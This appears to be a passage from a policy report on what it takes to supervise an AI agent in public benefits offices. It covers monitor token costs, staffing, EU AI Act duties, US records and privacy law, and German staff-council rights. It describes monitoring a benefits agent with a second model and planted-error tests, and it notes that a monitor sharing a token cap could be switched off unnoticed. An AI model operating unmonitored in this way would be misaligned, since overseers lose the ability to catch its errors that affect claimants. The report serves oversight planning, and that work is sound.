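In November 2026 GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, warned that federal use of AI could slow over the next eight to ten months. Agencies have relied on trials and introductory discounts, and will pay full price when those end. Suppliers also increasingly charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the bill grows with every document a model processes. Companies have begun to cap their employees' daily tokens, and Thomas said the same shift was under way in government, according to ExecutiveGov, citing GovCIO Media & Research.

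The discounts have lasted longer than this suggests. GSA announced that OpenAI's new federal offer takes 50% off for 27 months from October 2026, and GSA's price list shows 40% off for Anthropic's until January 2029. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google's deal, at $0.47 per agency, ran out on 15 November, but the company extended it to 28 February 2027. But Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's office for IT products, expects prices to "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

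The bigger change is that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer charge a nominal flat fee. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites the analyst firm Gartner as saying that usage-based prices make costs hard to predict. Agents make this worse because, McKinsey estimates, their work routinely takes five to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chatbot query. McKinsey also found that 93% of 120 companies had overspent their AI budgets, even though the price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen roughly tenfold a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Agencies Face AI Spending Surge as Subsidies End, McKinsey Warns*.

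For a rough estimate, suppose the benefits office uses a second language model to check all 3,000 of its agent's daily steps, reading 3,000 tokens for each, or 9 million tokens a day. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens, the monitor would cost $27 a day. If that price includes a 40% discount, losing the discount would raise the price to $5 per million and the daily cost to $45.

A monitor that rereads the whole enquiry at every step uses 5.5 times as many tokens over ten steps, because by the tenth step it is reading ten steps' worth of text. This raises the daily bill to about $149 with the discount and $248 without it.

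Staff time costs more than any of these. Checking the 32 daily alerts in the earlier example costs $267, at ten minutes each and $50 an hour. Halving the 30 false ones would save $125, more than the $99 that losing the discount would cost. An office that wants to cut costs should therefore work on the false alerts first. It can also leave simple checks, such as whether a change lowers a payment, to ordinary software that uses no tokens.

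A cap on tokens could do more harm than a higher token price. If the agent and its monitor share a cap and the office reaches it before the day ends, at least one of them has to stop. The monitor closes no enquiries, so nobody would notice any loss that day if it were switched off. The office should give the monitor its own allowance and stop the agent from changing records whenever the monitor is off.

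Some of Thomas's advice on saving money would also improve supervision. He suggests checking whether agents still have the information they need for a task, and resetting those that do not. An unusually high bill could alert the office to an agent stuck in a loop, but it would not have revealed the faulty household update, which cost no more than a correct one.

A supplier that charges by the token earns more when an agent gets stuck in a loop, as a former Defense Department official points out in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*. He prefers contracts that pay for results, and an executive order of April 2026 made fixed-price contracts with performance-based considerations the default for federal purchases. But if the office had paid for each closed enquiry, it would also have paid for the one the agent got wrong. It would need to deduct something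 for every decision a caseworker later reverses.

Budgets limit supervision by software most, because the office has to build a register, credentials and a trial calculation in its old payment software before the system saves anyone time. It then has to keep paying for tokens and for people to answer alerts. A central specialist unit can spread these costs over many departments. An operating department can start more cheaply by giving one caseworker fewer cases, although claimants then wait longer.

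### Who is left to do the supervising

In 2025, 317,000 people left the US federal government, according to Langevin. The figure covers every kind of job, so it doesn't show how many could have supervised an AI agent. But the cuts included whole digital teams, among them GSA's 18F and the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. The Biden administration had recruited at least 200 experts in AI and related work, many of whom were still on probation, so they were easier to dismiss. Langevin finds it hard to tell where the remaining expertise is.

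The Trump administration's main replacement, TechForce, hires early-career technologists for two-year terms. An agent that runs for five years would outlast two successive hires, and each would take some knowledge of the agent's faults with them when they left.

The British government also plans to create 2,000 technology and AI apprenticeships, and wants every public sector organisation to have a digital leader on its executive committee by 2026, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. Apprentices may become good specialists, but at first they won't know the agent or the benefit rules well. The German officials Schmitz and colleagues interviewed described a different shortage, of digital skills among ordinary staff.

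AI training for officials is common but general. The OECD found that 32 of 36 countries offer it. Twenty-eight teach the practical use of AI tools, 22 teach ethics and 20 teach data privacy and security. Only 13 teach the use of AI in public services, which is the closest to what the agent supervisor needs. Colombia's free diploma for public servants takes 80 hours, twice as long as the invented supervisor's week of training, but an official could still complete such a course without practising how to find planted errors in claimants' files.

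Staffing is the biggest obstacle to oversight by operating departments. If each of fifty agents needs half a supervisor's post, the government has to take the equivalent of 25 experienced caseworkers off casework, before it trains any deputies. A central unit with one specialist for every ten agents would need five people. Such specialists would be harder to find, and each resignation would remove a fifth of the unit's staff, but a government short of people can fill five posts sooner than 25.

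A week has 168 hours, so keeping one supervisor on duty day and night takes more than four full-time posts, even before allowing for holidays and sickness. Few offices could justify that for a benefits agent. It would be cheaper to let the agent read messages and draft changes at night but save nothing until the supervisor arrives in the morning.

### Chief AI officers with a second job

Some US chief AI officers are career officials with their own staff. Others are only acting in the post or combine it with unrelated duties and get little support, Langevin writes. The federal government sets no uniform qualifications or minimum resources for the job. At the General Services Administration (GSA), the chief AI officer is also the chief data officer and co-chairs the EDGE Board. Bill English, in the agency's inspector general's office, also holds two posts.

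It can help if the chief AI officer also holds another post. A chief information officer already controls the accounts an agent uses and can cut them off, whereas a new chief AI officer without staff might have to ask someone else to do it. But the officer's AI duties then compete for time with work such as keeping the agency's email running. The two jobs can also conflict. An officer who has promised to modernise a payment system by spring may be inclined to label the agent inside it a pilot to meet that deadline.

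There is no published count of officers who hold two posts in any country covered here, so it is hard to say how much holding two posts weakens oversight. A practical test would be to ask each officer how many hours they spent last month on systems already in use.

### A large department and a small agency

Langevin's comparison of the Department of Homeland Security with the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency shows how much capacity matters when agencies are under the same rules. Homeland Security uses AI in border control, transport security and law enforcement. It has a central governance structure, a detailed public inventory, and its own method for deciding which systems are high-risk. An official who wants a waiver must supply a written risk assessment for the specific system.

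The small agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, did not expect to need any waivers and had yet to finish its waiver policy and governance procedures. This matters even at a small agency, because a mistake about someone on parole can send that person back to prison.

Most of the work of supervising an agent is the same in a small agency as in a large one. Someone has to write the tests, set the alerts and confirm corrections, even if the agency has only one agent. A small agency would do better to borrow a specialist from a larger one. Homeland Security could build either the departmental or the central model, but it has lost its AI Corps and may not have the team it needs to carry out the procedures in its plan.

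### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The benefits agent would probably qualify, because the household changes it records alter payments. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but the office would struggle to argue that the agent only keeps records once one of those changes had reduced a payment.

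European Commission's *Article 26* gives the duties of organisations that use such a system, which the Act calls deployers. The benefits office would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the agent according to the supplier's instructions;
- suspend the agent and report the problem if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
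- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- inform staff and their representatives before using the agent at the workplace;
- tell claimants that AI makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own staff for oversight, so the reviewer could be a caseworker in the benefits office or a specialist at the centre. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove that oversight exists. An office should be able to name the reviewer and show what they may decide, when they intervene, and who they pass problems to.

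The duties fall short of continuous oversight in several ways. Offices must monitor an agent according to the supplier's instructions, but a supplier that sells the same agent to twenty countries is unlikely to cover one country's housing rules on temporary absences. It is also unclear how many errors in household size would amount to a risk to fundamental rights. An office that deletes its logs after six months could not explain an error to an auditor who arrives the following year.

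Article 27 adds an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which public bodies must complete before they first use most high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment includes how often the office will use the agent, which groups it may harm, how people will oversee it, and how claimants can complain. The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. First use triggers the assessment, but Article 27 does not require the authority to approve it. The office must update the assessment if it considers that something has changed, but nobody has to check whether the office has looked for changes.

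Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that public bodies may carry out a broader assessment than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use AI at all, and that the supplier cannot challenge either choice under EU law.

### When the EU duties begin

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are as follows, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text:

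| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties begin for the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties begin for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities must comply even if they were in use before the duties began |

If the benefits office launches its agent in November 2027, it can wait until August 2030 to comply, unless the agent's design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Agents change often, so the office's deadline may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, an office that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes.

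Legislators also softened the general AI training requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any individual's level. Article 26's stricter wording on people who oversee high-risk systems did not change. An office could therefore meet the general duty with an online course, but still break the law by letting someone whose only training was that course oversee a high-risk agent.

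### Rules that a new memorandum can replace

US federal agencies already have to monitor high-impact AI, well before the European duties begin. Their rules come from a memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum is binding, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such guidance, according to the OECD. But OMB's director can change the details by signing a new memorandum. One signed in 2025 dropped the yearly review by an uninvolved person, about a year after OMB had introduced it.

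The EU also changed its rules before most of them took effect, so a statute doesn't guarantee stability. The difference from the US is that the Parliament and the Council of member states both had to adopt the delay, and they published their reasons. A European benefits office planning a five-year supervision post can therefore rely a little more on its rules, while an American one gets rules sooner but may have to reorganise after the next election.

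A U.S. House report from the Congress that ended in January 2025 contains bill text that would have required agencies to define, understand and appropriately assign human roles in their use of AI. This requirement would have supported any of the four proposals, but it would not have specified which one an agency should choose.

### When an activity log becomes a federal record

US agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, so it matters whether an AI agent's log counts as a record. On 21 August 2026 the acting chief records officer, William Fischer, sent agencies advice on this question. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a log becomes a record when the agency captures it and uses it for official business, such as an investigation. Retention by an AI system is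 not enough. Likewise, an AI's answer is probably a record if staff save it and act on it, but probably not if nobody uses it.

Oddly, this means that the less an agency supervises its benefits agent, the less evidence it may have to preserve. The changed household entry is almost certainly a record, because the office relied on it to set a payment. The log that explains the change may not be one until somebody investigates. If a supervisor saves the log and uses it to correct payments, it becomes a record that the office has to keep. An office that never looks at the log might be free to delete it.

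There are good arguments against deleting a benefits log. The National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they need material to meet legal obligations, and agencies' records policies must protect the rights of people affected by government decisions. A log that shows why a claimant's payment fell seems to meet both tests. Agencies can destroy short-lived records they no longer need, but only if the records were needed for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, so a benefits log would probably not qualify.

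Each agency decides for itself, however, and the guidance was not written with agents in mind. In all five common uses of AI it lists, such as summarising documents and drafting text, a person requests an output and receives it. Information that stays on a supplier's platform also may not count as received by the agency. The benefits office should therefore copy the log into its own systems and set a retention period before launch. A period of several years would cover late complaints and audits, unlike the European minimum of six months.

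### Limits on sharing data between departments

In the housing case, the employment service might know that the son's course lasts three months. A program that looked this up could have stopped the faulty update without troubling anyone, but the law may not allow the program to look it up.

In the EU, the GDPR generally bars organisations from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. The employment service collected the course dates to arrange training, so the benefits office would need a legal basis to see them. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 lets staff within an agency see records they need for their work, but restricts disclosure to other agencies. Agencies usually need a written matching agreement to compare their records by computer when checking who is eligible for a federal benefit, and the agreement lasts up to 18 months before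 renewal.

That law also generally requires an agency to verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to object before reducing a payment because of such a match. This safeguard would not have applied to the claimant, because the agent misread her message and compared no databases. A benefits office could voluntarily adopt the same rule for its agent.

OMB's 2025 memorandum directs agencies to share data and AI tools, including code, across the federal government, but it cannot override the Privacy Act. A test for misread absences is much easier to share than the claimants' files that revealed the fault, because a specialist can replace the real messages in the test with invented ones.

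To find out whether the agent makes more mistakes with disabled claimants, the office has to know who is disabled. The EU's 2026 amendments allow deployers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to detect bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. But they may not let other parties access it. This makes the check easier for a specialist inside the public body than for outside reviewers, who might have to accept the office's totals or ask it to run the comparison while they watch.

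Law is the biggest obstacle to independent review, because an agency that invites auditors to read its logs can withdraw that access unless a statute requires it. The amended AI Act partly addresses this for bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. They can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the deployer where necessary. This could help an equality authority investigate a complaint, but it does not provide a live feed of the logs.

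### What German staff councils can demand

An agent's log also records the work of the person supervising it. It may include how many changes she approved, how long she spent on each, and how many planted errors she missed. Germany's federal staff representation law gives staff councils, the elected representatives of public employees, a right of co-determination over technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have interpreted this to include equipment that is merely capable of such monitoring. State laws, which differ in detail, cover state offices and municipalities.

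A German benefits office would therefore probably have to reach an agreement with its staff council before introducing the agent's log, a monitor or a monthly test with planted errors, whereas the AI Act only requires it to inform employees and their representatives. The need for agreement affects departmental oversight most directly, because that is where caseworkers are observed, but a central monitor that timed their answers to alerts would raise the same issue.

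The council might accept the test on condition that managers see only group results. That would protect staff from unfair appraisals, but it could hide a serious weakness. If one reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors and another finds eight, the group's average of 13 doesn't show whose queue is unsafe. A better compromise would be to show each reviewer's results to that reviewer and a trainer, and forbid the use of those results in appraisals. The trainer could move a struggling reviewer to other work until they improved.

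Talks with the staff council take time, and an office that starts them a week before launch will have to postpone either the agent or its supervision. The talks can also improve the design, because the staff council is likely to hear about impossible workloads before the head of benefits does.

### What each reform needs

Central directives can change contract terms within months. GSA first proposed contract terms for language models in March 2026, revised them twice after complaints from industry, and applied them to new tenders from 19 October, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the normal purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts while formal rule-making continues. The clause covers government data, security incident reporting and AI system performance. A government could use the same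 method to require suppliers to hand over logs and announce new models.

The head of the public body could make many of the cheapest reforms this month by their decision alone. The table assumes the body already has an agent in use. "Enough" in the table means no higher authority has to act.

| Reform | Internal order | Central directive | New money | New statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent supervisor pause the agent | Enough | Only to make it standard everywhere | No | No |
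| Reserve hours for supervision and train a deputy | Enough | Only to set a minimum | Yes, unless the office handles fewer cases | No |
| Keep logs long enough for audits and complaints | Usually enough | Useful for a common period | Some, for storage | Only to set a legal minimum |
| Register every agent and its owner across government | Covers one body only | Enough | A little | No |
| Bring back yearly reviews by an uninvolved person in the US | Enough for one agency | Enough for all agencies | Yes, for reviewers | Only to stop a later government from dropping them |
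| Make suppliers announce new models in advance | Enough for a new contract | Enough for all new contracts | Perhaps, if suppliers raise prices | No |
| Have software hold changes that lower a payment | Enough, though German offices probably need the staff council's agreement | Not needed | Yes, to build it and answer alerts | No |
| Share specialists with small agencies | Enough if both agencies agree | Useful to set up a central pool | Yes | Usually not |
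| Give outside auditors a live log | Enough while the agency is willing | Enough until someone withdraws it | Yes, for auditors | Needed for a lasting right |
| Check an agent's work against other departments' records | Only where the law already allows it | Cannot override data protection law | Yes | Needed where the law forbids it |
| Let an independent body delay a launch | Not enough | Enough only for a body inside the executive | Yes | Needed for real independence |
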